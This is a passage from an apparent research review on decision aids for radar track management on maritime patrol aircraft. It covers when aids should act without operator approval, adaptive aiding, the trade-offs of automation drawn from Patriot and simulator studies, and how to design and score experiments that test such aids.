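**Starting a track** is the easiest action to leave to an aid. In the earlier examples, a false track in moderate clutter lasted 80 seconds on average, while the tracker took 137 seconds to open a track on a boat with a detection probability of 0.4. If a minute of false track does as much harm as a minute of delay, an aid that spots a possible boat early should start a track when its confidence exceeds 80 / (80 + 137) = 37%, even when the track is more likely to be false than real. The aid should limit the number of such tracks, because a hundred of them would hide the rest of the picture. It could draw them faintly until more plots arrive.

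**Merging** two tracks is less urgent, and a wrong merger can remove a real vessel, such as a tug's tow, from the display. The aid should either ask first or show the pair as one symbol while keeping both tracks running, so that it can separate them automatically if the distance between them changes.

Deleting a suspected false track saves little, because most such tracks soon disappear anyway. If the track belongs to a real boat, the tracker may take 137 seconds to find the boat again, or 11 minutes if the detection probability is only 0.2. Suppose losing a real boat for a minute does ten times as much harm as showing a false track for a minute. The aid then needs 94% confidence that a track is false before deleting it, or 99% if the detection probability is 0.2. Hiding a doubtful track is safer than deleting it, because the tracker can keep updating it and the operator can bring it back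 with one key. An aid should always ask before removing a track that someone has labelled.

The aid can add a question mark to a doubtful vessel name without asking, since an unnecessary question mark only leads to an extra check. It should ask before naming an unidentified track unless the evidence is very strong, because the crew may lose interest in the track once it has a name. It should always ask before sending an identity to a patrol vessel, because the crew cannot undo that.

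A vessel's movement usually puts little time pressure on a decision. A boat making ten knots covers about 0.8 nautical miles in five minutes, so it will still be nearby when the operator answers. The aircraft's movement creates more urgency, because at 200 knots it covers almost 17 nautical miles in the same time, and a small boat may by then be out of range. An aid therefore has a better reason to collect a radar image without asking than to change an identity, since the chance to collect the image may be lost while the aid waits for an answer.

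Acting unless the operator objects works as a compromise only if the operator sees the announcement. Suppose the operator alternates between two minutes at the display and two minutes on other work, and the aid waits 30 seconds before acting. If the announcement comes in the first 90 seconds of an absence, the aid acts before the operator returns. This happens 90 / 240 = 38% of the time, so the operator has no chance to object to more than a third of the actions. With a two-minute wait, the operator would always be back before the aid acted, but if a merger can wait that long, the aid could just as well ask for approval.

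### Aiding that changes with the workload

A fixed rule for when an aid can act without asking may work in a quiet hour but not in a busy one. Adaptive aiding adjusts the amount or kind of help to suit the situation or the operator's state. William Rouse, who introduced the idea in 1988, proposed giving help only when a person needs it to meet the demands of the job. The aid should also hand work back when the workload falls, because an operator with too little to do can lose track of events.

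de Greef and Arciszewski separate two uses of this. In local aiding, the computer deals with one item that the operator has missed, such as an unidentified aircraft that has come within a set distance of the ship. In global aiding, it takes over part of the work because the operator has too much of it. Both need a trigger, and the common kinds have different weaknesses:

| Trigger | Example on a patrol aircraft | Weakness |
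|---|---|---|
| Event | An unidentified boat is about to enter a closed area | Takes no account of how busy the operator is |
| Operator performance | Answers to alerts become slower | Reacts only after performance has fallen |
| Physiological measure | Heart rate or brain activity changes | The body reacts late, and extra effort can look like overload |
| Model of workload | The number of unidentified tracks rises | Measures the demands of the job, not how well this person is coping |

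An earlier paper, *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski, 2007), shows how hard it is to make a performance trigger work. The researchers used recordings of Dutch naval officers in a simulator. The ship's computer signalled whenever new evidence conflicted with the officer's assessment of a track, and the researchers timed the replies. One officer took 32.9 seconds on average, with a standard error of 3 seconds, so the trigger point was 35.9 seconds.

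In one scenario, the officer was slower than this normal range on seven of 21 signals and faster on 12. A trigger that reacted to every slow answer would have switched on help for a third of the signals. Part of the problem is the standard error, which measures how precisely the researchers knew the average. Single answers vary much more. The signals also came in bursts, with one gap of more than seven minutes when the computer received no new data on the officer's performance.

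The researchers proposed adding a workload model with three parts: the share of time the work occupies, its difficulty, and how often the person must switch between tasks. A common guideline is to keep work to no more than 70 to 80% of the available time. Suppose an airborne operator spends 40% of the time on the radio and camera. A 75% limit leaves 35% of each hour for checking tracks, enough for 210 checks of six seconds each. If the number of tracks rose from 100 to 300, the operator could no longer check each one even once an hour.

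A model can also predict upcoming work. The Dutch design projects each track's movement to estimate how many tracks will soon enter the operator's area. An aircraft flying at 200 knots towards a fishing fleet 30 nautical miles away would have nine minutes' warning, enough for the operator to agree to extra help before the workload rises.

Physiological triggers are at an earlier stage. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) trained a model to estimate from people's eye movements whether they trusted an automatic alert system too much or too little for its reliability. They analysed data from ten participants, who watched up to ten moving targets and accepted or rejected alerts from systems with four levels of reliability. Participants rated their trust only after every six decisions, so the researchers used a second model to estimate trust between ratings, and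 the eye-movement model was trained partly on those estimates. It was also designed to predict reported trust, which may not show how much people rely on an aid. The tired sonar operators described earlier reported less trust but relied on their cues no less.

### Should the operator or the computer decide when help starts?

Either the operator or the computer can activate an aid, and an early study compared the two approaches. In *Studies of dynamic task allocation in an aerial search environment*, Morris, Rouse and Ward (1988) ran two experiments in which people identified targets in aerial scenes while steering to correct a drifting marker. They worked without an aid, with an aid they could assign to the identification task themselves, or with one that took over when a model of human performance indicated a need.

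People did better overall when an aid was available, and best when the computer decided when to use it, but they preferred to decide for themselves. Having an aid available also improved the work they did without it, but only when they chose when to use it, possibly because choosing made them pay more attention to both tasks. The need for help depended on earlier conditions as well as present ones, so a trigger based only on the current number of tracks could withdraw help while the operator is still catching up.

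The Dutch researchers later tested adaptive help on more realistic work. Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy identified vessels and aircraft around a simulated ship, defended it and directed a helicopter. The system adapted mainly in response to slow answers and disagreements between the officer and the computer. In high-workload scenarios, participants performed clearly better with adaptation than without it, and they reported about the same workload and trust.

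Asking people how busy they are may not show when they are falling behind. In the runs without adaptive help, officers and assistants answered more slowly and left more signals waiting in smuggling scenarios than in conventional warfare scenarios, but rated their workload no higher. The smuggling scenarios had more ambiguous tracks, and de Greef and Arciszewski think the participants had limited their attention to a smaller area around the ship to keep the work manageable. One participant said his rating should have been the maximum for much of the time, because he had not finished the job.

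An airborne operator could also keep their workload down by concentrating on the nearest boats, so an aid triggered by reported workload would stay off while distant vessels went unchecked. A trigger based on performance can also mislead. The warfare officers left more signals waiting than their assistants did, but they had been trained to concentrate on difficult cases, so some of the delay may have been good judgement.

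In *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) tested a different kind of aid, a filter that enlarged important tracks and faded the rest. Six people took part in the study, which was done at Chalmers University of Technology with the radar manufacturer Saab. Five of them had military experience of such systems. In each one-minute round, black rings marked five of 150 targets every ten seconds, and participants had to click on as many of these as they could. The filter highlighted three of each five and faded the other two, to imitate an aid that hides some useful information. The researchers chose which targets to highlight, so no AI was involved.

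To raise the workload, the experimenters also had participants listen to letters and report when one matched the letter before it or, in the hardest version, the letter two places earlier.

| Extra task | Better with the filter | Better without it | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Match the previous letter | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Match the letter two places earlier | 4 | 1 | 1 |

When there was no extra task, every participant felt at least as much in control without the filter as with it. With the hardest version of the task, participants tended to feel more in control with the filter. They found nearly all the highlighted targets but had more trouble finding the ringed targets that the filter had faded, which for a patrol crew could be the small boats.

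The result under high workload is encouraging but weak. Leaving out the tie, four of five people did better with the filter, but if the filter made no difference, at least four of five would do better with it 19% of the time by chance. The filter stayed on or off for a whole round, so the test measured its value but not the effect of switching it on during a task. In an earlier part of the project, experienced operators could follow an automatic change in one window of the display, but two simultaneous changes confused them and they could not make sense of three. They also wanted to know the reasons for the AI's priorities and to be able to override it or turn it off.

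### The case for handing over more of the job

An operator with hundreds of tracks already leaves most of them unchecked, so if every correction needs approval, many may never be made. On an uncrewed aircraft, the software also cannot get approval if the data link drops out, so it must either act without approval or miss the opportunity.

Brown tested how far software could learn an operator's decisions on a simulated fisheries patrol, from choosing a track to declaring a vessel illegal. He compared a Bayesian network with inverse reinforcement learning. The network links the facts about a track to each possible decision and learns the probabilities from examples. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from examples that would explain the operator's choices, then selects the actions that earn the highest reward.

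For each amount of training data, Brown trained 20 versions and tested them on 100 decisions that they had not seen. He set a target of 95% agreement, based on a study of how accurate a system must be for operators to find it usable. These are some of the results from the settings that worked well:

| Decision | Agreement with the operator | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between tracks with and without AIS | 96% | 10 |
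| Choose tracks whose speed or size conflicts with AIS | 96% | 40 |
| Narrow the radar scan or call the vessel | 96–99.5% | 200 |
| Fly towards the vessel | 98–99.5% | 200 |
| Choose the direction of approach | At least 95% | 400 |
| Declare the vessel illegal, leave it or keep looking | 100% | About 60 |

The two methods were about equally accurate, and the choice between them made less difference than how Brown divided continuous values, such as speed, into ranges. With wide ranges, the software needed few examples, but its accuracy often stopped improving below 95%. Narrow ranges usually required more examples. The software chose the direction of approach with only 57% accuracy when it used just the previous move, but with over 95% when it used the previous two. Brown preferred the Bayesian network because an operator can inspect the probabilities behind each decision.

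The percentages measure agreement with Brown himself, who stood in for the radar operators he could not study and followed advice from Leonardo. A professional's choices might be less regular and therefore harder to learn. The simulator also displayed the probability that a vessel was acting illegally, which made the final decision much easier than judging a radar image. If a vessel required all nine decisions in Brown's three tasks, and disagreements were independent, software that agreed with him on 95% of individual decisions would match the whole sequence only 0.95⁹ = 63% of the time.

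None of the nine decisions involves checking whether the track still follows the same vessel. If the track switched to another vessel, software that perfectly imitated an operator's choices would therefore investigate the wrong one, as the operator would.

Progress in recognising ships strengthens the case for automation. Lockheed Martin (2025) reports a flight test on the US west coast in which AI classified ships in synthetic aperture radar images in near real time. The software then gave the radar new tasks based on what it had detected, and ran on small computers without a ground station. The company says the technology will let crews tell warships from civilian vessels without analysing images by hand. Its announcement shows that these functions worked together in flight, but gives no accuracy figures.

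Redirecting the radar is only partly reversible. The antenna can return to its previous search, but it cannot recover the sweeps it missed, and tracks that coasted in the meantime may pick up clutter. An aid that redirects the radar should therefore limit each interruption and show the operator which tracks are coasting as a result.

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes an experiment at Georgia Tech in which 28 people in a flight simulator classified ships along a coast while software flew the aircraft. Some ships were armed and damaged the aircraft if it came too close. One automated pilot followed a fixed route unless the participant changed it, and the other also steered around the armed ships.

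The avoiding pilot limited how quickly the aircraft could approach a danger zone, and the limit was stricter at shorter distances. For example, a limit of 1% of the remaining distance per second would allow 100 metres per second at ten kilometres, but only 10 metres per second at one kilometre. At each moment, the software chose the steering command closest to the intended one from those that met the limit for every ship.

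When there were many ships, the avoiding pilot greatly reduced the damage, though missions took longer. This was the clearest benefit of independent action in the study, and it came when participants were busiest. But the software sometimes failed to find a command that satisfied all the limits. When that happened, it kept flying without warning participants, and those who did not take over in time entered the danger zone.

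In the busy condition, 70.3% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation with the fixed-route pilot, but only 44.4% did with the avoiding one. This gap may overstate the loss of awareness, because participants had to recall the number of red targets with the fixed-route pilot but name the least populated quarter of the search area with the avoiding one. They looked at the operator's display about equally often with either pilot, so there is no sign that they had stopped watching. The silent failures are stronger evidence of a risk, because automation can fail in the crowded conditions where people need it most and may leave them only seconds to notice.

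### The case for keeping the operator in charge

Patriot, a US Army missile-defence system, is the best-known warning about leaving people to supervise automation. Its computer tracks and classifies objects in the air and can fire with little human involvement. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. But it also attacked friendly forces, particularly during the 2003 Iraq war, and they attribute these attacks to misclassified tracks.

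Hawley and colleagues describe two dangers of moving people from direct control to supervision. People can lose awareness of the situation because they no longer build the picture themselves, and their skills can decline through lack of use. The Klein Associates review also raised the concern about declining skills on warships. Hawley and colleagues draw both dangers from wider research and do not measure how much each contributed to the Patriot attacks.

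Interviews with Patriot soldiers point to a more specific problem. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators, most of whom ranked eight problems by the harm they could do to a mission. A score of 8 meant the most harmful:

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
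| Failure to combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role | 5.1 |
| Attention fixed on one thing | 4.8 |
| Not knowing what mode the system is in | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically | 3.0 |
| Managing settings and firing decisions at the same time | 2.8 |

Uncritical acceptance may not be rare despite its low score, since people may not notice it in themselves. Technical specialists who knew the system well appeared more concerned than others about uncritical acceptance, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison. The high score for incomplete understanding matters for tracker supervision because an operator who does not know that labels can swap when targets pass close together has no reason to check them afterwards.

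Acting without asking can also make it unclear who is responsible for an identification. If an aid attaches a name after 30 seconds without an objection, the record may suggest that the operator accepted it, even if the operator was on the radio the whole time. Operators cannot fairly be held responsible for a decision they had no chance to examine. The console should record whether a person or the aid assigned each identity, and include that in any report sent to another unit.

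A Patriot crew defending against a ballistic missile may have very little time, and it cannot undo a hit on a friendly aircraft. A maritime patrol crew can usually take another look at a boat, and a wrong label more often wastes time than leads to deaths. These differences weaken the case against automatic track corrections but do not remove it, because a patrol aircraft's reports may reach a warship whose crew has to decide whether to fire.

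Supporters of automation can answer that Patriot's crews need it. Hawley and colleagues conclude that modern air defence is too fast and complex to manage without automation, and they criticise only automation that is poorly planned. Better training is one remedy. Drzymala and colleagues propose seven training measures, which they based on the interviews and did not test. Supporters can also point out that manual work does not guarantee awareness. The naval operators in the Gulf of Tonkin missed many aircraft while tracking by hand, and manual practice gave the Toronto participants no lasting advantage.

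Those who want the operator in charge can reply that a patrol's slower pace removes the main reason for accepting Patriot's risks. If a boat will still be there in five minutes, the aid can usually wait for an answer. They can also question whether automation will free operators to catch its mistakes, since the heavy users in Toronto had spare time and still left swaps uncorrected. An aid that takes over more work should therefore give the operator specific checks to make.

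Adaptive aiding could combine the two approaches, but it gives the operator something else to supervise. Four levels of automation for each of the four track actions make 256 possible combinations, and an operator returning from a radio call would have to know which one was active. A simpler design would keep merging, deleting and identifying at fixed levels and vary only the help with starting tracks. Before the flight, the crew could set the number of tracks at which that help begins. The operator would still control the rule, as participants in the 1988 experiments preferred, but wouldn't have to stop to switch on the aid at the busiest moment.

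## How can one test whether an aid helps?

Before a crew lets an aid start tracks at busy times, someone should check that it improves the picture. The easiest test is to replay a recording through the tracker with and without the aid and compare the resulting tracks with the vessels' true positions. This test needs no operators, but the score can improve even when the picture gets worse.

### Why a better tracker score can mean a worse picture

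Dietrich (2001), in *Performance Metrics for Correlation and Tracking Algorithms*, scored simulated air surveillance separately for missed aircraft, extra tracks, swaps, broken tracks, and errors in position and speed. Dietrich also separately measured aircraft while they were manoeuvring or within 100 metres of each other. An average over a whole run could have hidden failures in those brief periods.

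Separate measures do not settle which of two trackers is better when one misses fewer vessels and the other makes fewer swaps. The trajectory generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment (TGOSPA) metric combines them into one number. Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2024), in *TGOSPA Metric Parameters Selection and Evaluation for Visual Multi-object Tracking*, explain how to choose its settings. On each scan, the metric pairs real objects with tracks, and it chooses the pairings that give the lowest total over the whole recording. In its simplest form, the total is:

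- sum of position errors + (c / 2) × (missed objects + false objects) + γ × track switches

Here c is the cut-off distance, beyond which a track no longer counts as following an object. The penalty γ applies each time an object changes from one track to another. The full version raises the distances and penalties to a power before adding them, and a higher power gives large position errors more weight.

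Suppose two trackers follow 100 vessels for an hour, with a scan every ten seconds, and the tester sets c to 400 metres and γ to 1,000 metres. If one tracker's positions are five metres more accurate on average, its total is lower by 5 × 100 × 360 = 180,000 metres. Each swap gives two vessels the wrong track, which adds 2,000 metres. The more accurate tracker could therefore make 89 more swaps and still get the better score. An operator would hardly notice the five metres, but any of those swaps could lead the operator to send a patrol vessel to the wrong boat.

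With these settings, the score even penalises corrections. If an operator notices a swap after five minutes and exchanges the labels, a score that follows the labels counts two more switches, so the swap adds 4,000 metres instead of the 2,000 it would have added uncorrected. If position errors are left out, γ would have to exceed 12,000 metres for correcting the swap to score better than ignoring it.

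Krejčí and colleagues emphasise that the settings must suit the application, and say that switches often matter little in live surveillance. Switches matter far more on a patrol that has identified some of its vessels. Other common scores can miss them altogether. In a two-second video of two pedestrians crossing, two trackers got perfect marks on two widely used scores, although one had briefly swapped the pedestrians and the other had outlined the hidden pedestrian poorly.

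### Measuring the operator and tracker together

Even a well-chosen tracking score describes only the tracks, and in the Toronto experiments a better tracker left some users with more misassociations. A test of an aid therefore has to measure the picture after the operator has worked on it. Each of the main measures can mislead if used alone:

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Time to notice an error | It leaves out errors that nobody notices |
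| Share of errors corrected | It ignores damage to correct tracks |
| Correct tracks wrongly changed | An operator who changes nothing gets a perfect score |
| Workload | It may fall because the operator has stopped checking |
| Mission result | It also depends on the weather, the traffic and luck |

Suppose each of 24 errors would last 20 minutes if nobody corrected it. Without an aid, operators correct ten of them after one minute each and miss the other 14. With the aid, they correct 20 after three minutes each and miss four. The aid cuts the total time for which tracks are wrong from 290 minutes to 140. It would look like a failure if judged only by the average time to correct an error, which triples.

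*INCOMMANDS TDP* (McFadden, 2009), a guide to designing and evaluating decision aids for Canadian frigates, also recommends measuring situation awareness, fatigue, trust and whether operators accept the aid. Pausing the simulation to ask operators what is happening is a safer way to measure awareness than having them rate their own, because self-ratings can reflect confidence more than knowledge.

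### Setting up the experiment

A sound experiment compares four arrangements on the same recorded scenarios, with errors planted at known times:

- **Operator alone:** the operator works from plots, which shows what a person can do without the tracker.
- **Tracker alone:** the software runs without corrections, which shows whether operators improve its picture or damage it.
- **Operator with tracker:** this is present practice, and the baseline for judging the aid.
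- **Operator with tracker and aid:** any improvement over the baseline is the aid's effect.

Testers can also replay the scenarios with software that accepts every suggestion the aid makes. This takes none of the operators' time and shows whether their judgement adds anything to the aid's suggestions.

The recordings take some planning. Miller, Blais and Green (2020) report in *Modeling the Operational Value of Data Fusion on ASW and Other Missions* that P-8 crews were erasing recordings of their oldest missions when they needed tapes for new flights. A recording also has to include the true positions of small boats, so the testers might put satellite-positioning loggers on some of them. To plant a swap, they can exchange the labels of two targets just after the targets pass close to each other. A recording doesn't change when the operator narrows the radar scan or asks the pilots to turn,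 so testing those decisions requires a simulator.

Each operator should see a given recording only once, because they would remember its errors the second time. Testers can rotate the recordings so that each one appears equally often with and without the aid, and have half the operators use the aid first. All operators need enough practice to learn how reliable the aid is.

The scenarios must include cases in which the aid is wrong: swaps it misses, alerts on correct tracks, and bad repairs. If the aid misses only one swap in ten, a realistic mix contains too few misses to study, so the testers should plant extra ones and then weight the results to match the real miss rate. Suppose operators correct 50% of swaps without the aid, but with it they correct 80% of the swaps it flags and 30% of those it misses. If the aid misses half the swaps in the test, operators correct 55% overall. In service,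 where it misses one in ten, they would correct 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. The aid is worth having on these figures, but the fall from 50% to 30% on the swaps it misses suggests that operators now rely on it to find swaps.

### When errors are rare

If twelve operators fly for two hours each in every condition and meet one error an hour, the experiment yields 12 × 2 × 1 = 24 errors per condition. If they correct 12 of the 24 without the aid and 17 with it, the improvement is 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to +48 points, so the aid could be slightly harmful or extremely good.

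Testers need about 93 errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 50% to 70%. At one error an hour, each condition would require 47 operators for two hours each, or twelve operators for almost eight hours each.

Planting six errors an hour is cheaper. The twelve operators would then meet 144 errors per condition, and the confidence interval for the same improvement would run from 10 to 32 points. That interval is too narrow, because some operators are more careful than others, so one person's results are not independent. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, twelve errors give as much information as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 3.75 independent ones, and two give as much as 1.67. Six times as many errors therefore provide only 2.25 times as much information. Testing every operator in both conditions recovers some of the lost precision, because differences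 between operators partly cancel out.

A test with frequent errors may also exaggerate how well operators manage without the aid, because an operator who finds a swap every ten minutes will expect more swaps and check more often.

A test with more wrong tracks than operators see in service may also make the aid look more useful than it is. In the earlier example of 200 tracks, four were wrong and 27% of alerts were real. If 24 were wrong, the same aid would produce 21.6 real alerts and 8.8 false ones, so 71% would be real. Operators would then have good reason to trust the alerts during the test, but they might learn to ignore them in service.

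Testers can estimate this distortion by running some sessions at one error an hour and others at six. They can also use an eye tracker to record how often operators look at each track, which provides data even when no errors occur. If the aid doubles the time between looks at unflagged tracks, the errors it misses will probably last longer, even if too few occur in the test to show this. Damage to correct tracks is easier to measure because correct tracks far outnumber incorrect ones.

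### How much of the aid's benefit do people get?

An aid may help operators, but much less than it could. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured this shortfall in a laboratory task much simpler than radar work. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. Before each image, a simulated aid gave its own judgement, which was right 93% of the time.

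The researchers measured sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of image apart:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If a person and an aid make independent errors, the best way to combine them is to weight each one's evidence by its sensitivity. The pair then achieves:

- best d′ = √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid²)

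In the first experiment, people working alone had a d′ of about 2, and the aid's was 3, so the best possible value was √13 = 3.6. Converted to the share of correct answers, the results were roughly:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 84% |
| Person with aid | 90% |
| Aid alone | 93% |
| Best possible combination | 96% |

The aid helped, but people got only about half of the available improvement and would have done better by copying it every time. Comparing only people with and without the aid would have shown the improvement but not this shortfall.

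The aid in the first experiment also showed a number for the strength of its evidence. A second experiment left that number out, and people did just as well, so they had apparently made little use of it. The best possible performance is lower with an aid that gives only a yes or no. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* approximates it by subtracting 0.3 × d′ of person × d′ of aid under the square root, which gives a best d′ of 3.3, or about 95% correct. A third experiment added points for correct answers, but people still fell well short of the best possible performance.

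Overall, people performed about as well as they would have by following the aid on a random 93% of trials and their own judgement on the rest. But they leaned towards the aid's answer much less than that strategy implies, so it is unclear how they combined the aid's judgement with their own.

A more reliable aid can widen the gap between how well people perform with it and how well they could. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance. But people came closest to the ideal with the 60% aid, because they were right to give its advice little weight, whereas they gave the better aids too little. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people combined their judgements with an aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people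 combined theirs. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found similarly poor use of an aid in a more realistic search.

A tester could calculate the same benchmark for swaps by measuring how well the operator and the aid each distinguish swapped tracks from correct ones. If the two together do worse than the aid alone, a more accurate aid may bring little benefit until the display or the division of work changes. The formula would overestimate how well they could do together if both relied on the same plots, because their errors would then be related. Participants in the laboratory task could also learn more easily than radar operators, because they found out after every image whether they had been right.

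### Tests with aircrews and ships' crews

*Application of desktop human in the loop simulation to study air operations*, by Sheehan and Mukerjee, describes an Australian defence laboratory's test of a function that automatically started tracks on strong echoes. Four experienced operators of the AP-3C Orion patrol aircraft acted as pilot, tactical commander, radar operator and camera operator in a simulator. They had to detect and track as many vessels as possible around a shipping lane, with and without the function.

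The function reduced workload and increased mission effectiveness, though Sheehan and Mukerjee give no figures. They thought it more important that structured discussions with the crew revealed human-factors problems that limited the benefit. The test involved only one crew of four operators, so it is better evidence that such problems exist than of how much the function helps.

*Virtual Battle Experiment AS-4* (Huf, Arulampalam and Manning, 2006) describes in more detail a simulated submarine patrol from August 2003. Three experienced naval operators managed tracks at the same time in the same scenario. One had only the submarine's own sensors, which reached 10 to 20 nautical miles. The other two also received tracks from two frigates and an uncrewed aircraft, whose radars reached 30 to 60 nautical miles. One of these two worked under the submarine's commander and the other independently.

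The picture improved for both networked operators. Early in the run, they had 50 to 70% more detections than the operator without the network, and they held the two hostile frigates for 30 to 60% longer. Most of this improvement came from the longer reach of the other units' sensors, so the experiment provides little evidence about aids that work with the same radar data.

Combining tracks sometimes made position estimates less accurate. The independent operator's display showed one hostile frigate more than three kilometres from its true position for over an hour. Nobody used the available display of position uncertainty. It might not have helped, because the share of vessels inside their uncertainty areas varied so much.

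Every five minutes, the operators rated their workload on screen from 1 to 7. According to the report's abstract, networking raised workload, but only the operator working under the commander gave high ratings. The independent operator had the same data and a very similar task, but reported very low workload. Huf and colleagues suggest that discussing the picture with the commander may have caused the difference. Because there was only one person in each role, the difference could also have been between individuals. The operator without the network rated his understanding of the situation highly, even though he could see only a small part of it.

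The comparison had other weaknesses. There was only one run, and the two networked operators could advise each other, so their results were not independent. Huf and colleagues call the study exploratory and say it could not show whether the fuller picture helped the submarine's mission.

Australia later tested how closely a ship's combat system should be linked to an uncrewed aircraft. *Integrating an air vehicle capability in the maritime environment* (2018), from the country's defence research organisation, DST, describes the first experiment, which examined where the aircraft's operators should sit. *Human Experimentation to Guide Requirements for Future Navy Maritime Tactical Uninhabited Aerial*, by Fletcher, Cockshell and colleagues, reports the second, which compared four levels of data sharing. In a simulator, navy operators built up a picture of the surrounding area or protected an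 oil rig.

| Change | Effect on performance | Effect on the crew |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's operations room sees the aircraft's video and where its sensors are pointing | No significant change | Some operators talk less |
| The operations room also sees the aircraft's pending tracks, before its crew has processed them | More detections and faster identification | The warfare officer's workload falls, and the electronic warfare operator's rises slightly |
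| The aircraft's sensor operator sees the ship's pending tracks and moves into the operations room | Mostly no significant change | More talking, but operators prefer the arrangement |

The main improvement came with sharing tracks earlier, but the same change removed an electronic warfare operator from the aircraft's control station, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Operators preferred sitting together even though it brought little measurable improvement, which is a reason to collect opinions as well as performance data, not instead of it. Fletcher and colleagues report the direction of each change but not its size.

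Miller and colleagues planned a test of Minotaur, the mission software that combines sensor data on patrol aircraft, but did not measure its benefit. In their proposed simulation, a P-8A would fly the same scenario twice, once with the crew combining most sensor data by hand and once with software doing it automatically. The aircraft would have to find three enemy warships among three decoys, 80 merchant ships and scattered fishing boats. Every 15 minutes, analysts would compare the crew's picture with the true one, recording the percentage of vessels it contained and the average position error. They would also measure how long the aircraft took to identify each warship and decoy.

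The US Navy's analysts suggested many other measures, including the number of duplicate tracks, breaks in tracks, and the share of mission time spent re-identifying vessels. These would show more directly whether the software reduces the operator's work of repairing tracks.

Pandemic restrictions kept Miller and colleagues from the classified performance data, so they proposed representing Minotaur as an imaginary sensor with a long range and a very low error rate. In their outline, the software sets aside every vessel that broadcasts AIS, and a ship-length measurement always distinguishes a warship from a decoy. A simulation with those assumptions would almost certainly favour Minotaur, because it leaves out false AIS reports, wrong matches and operators who accept them. Miller and colleagues recommend running the simulation with many error rates and using the results that match Minotaur's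 measured performance. Those measurements would have to come from crews using the software, because testing the software alone would not account for the errors that operators correct or add.
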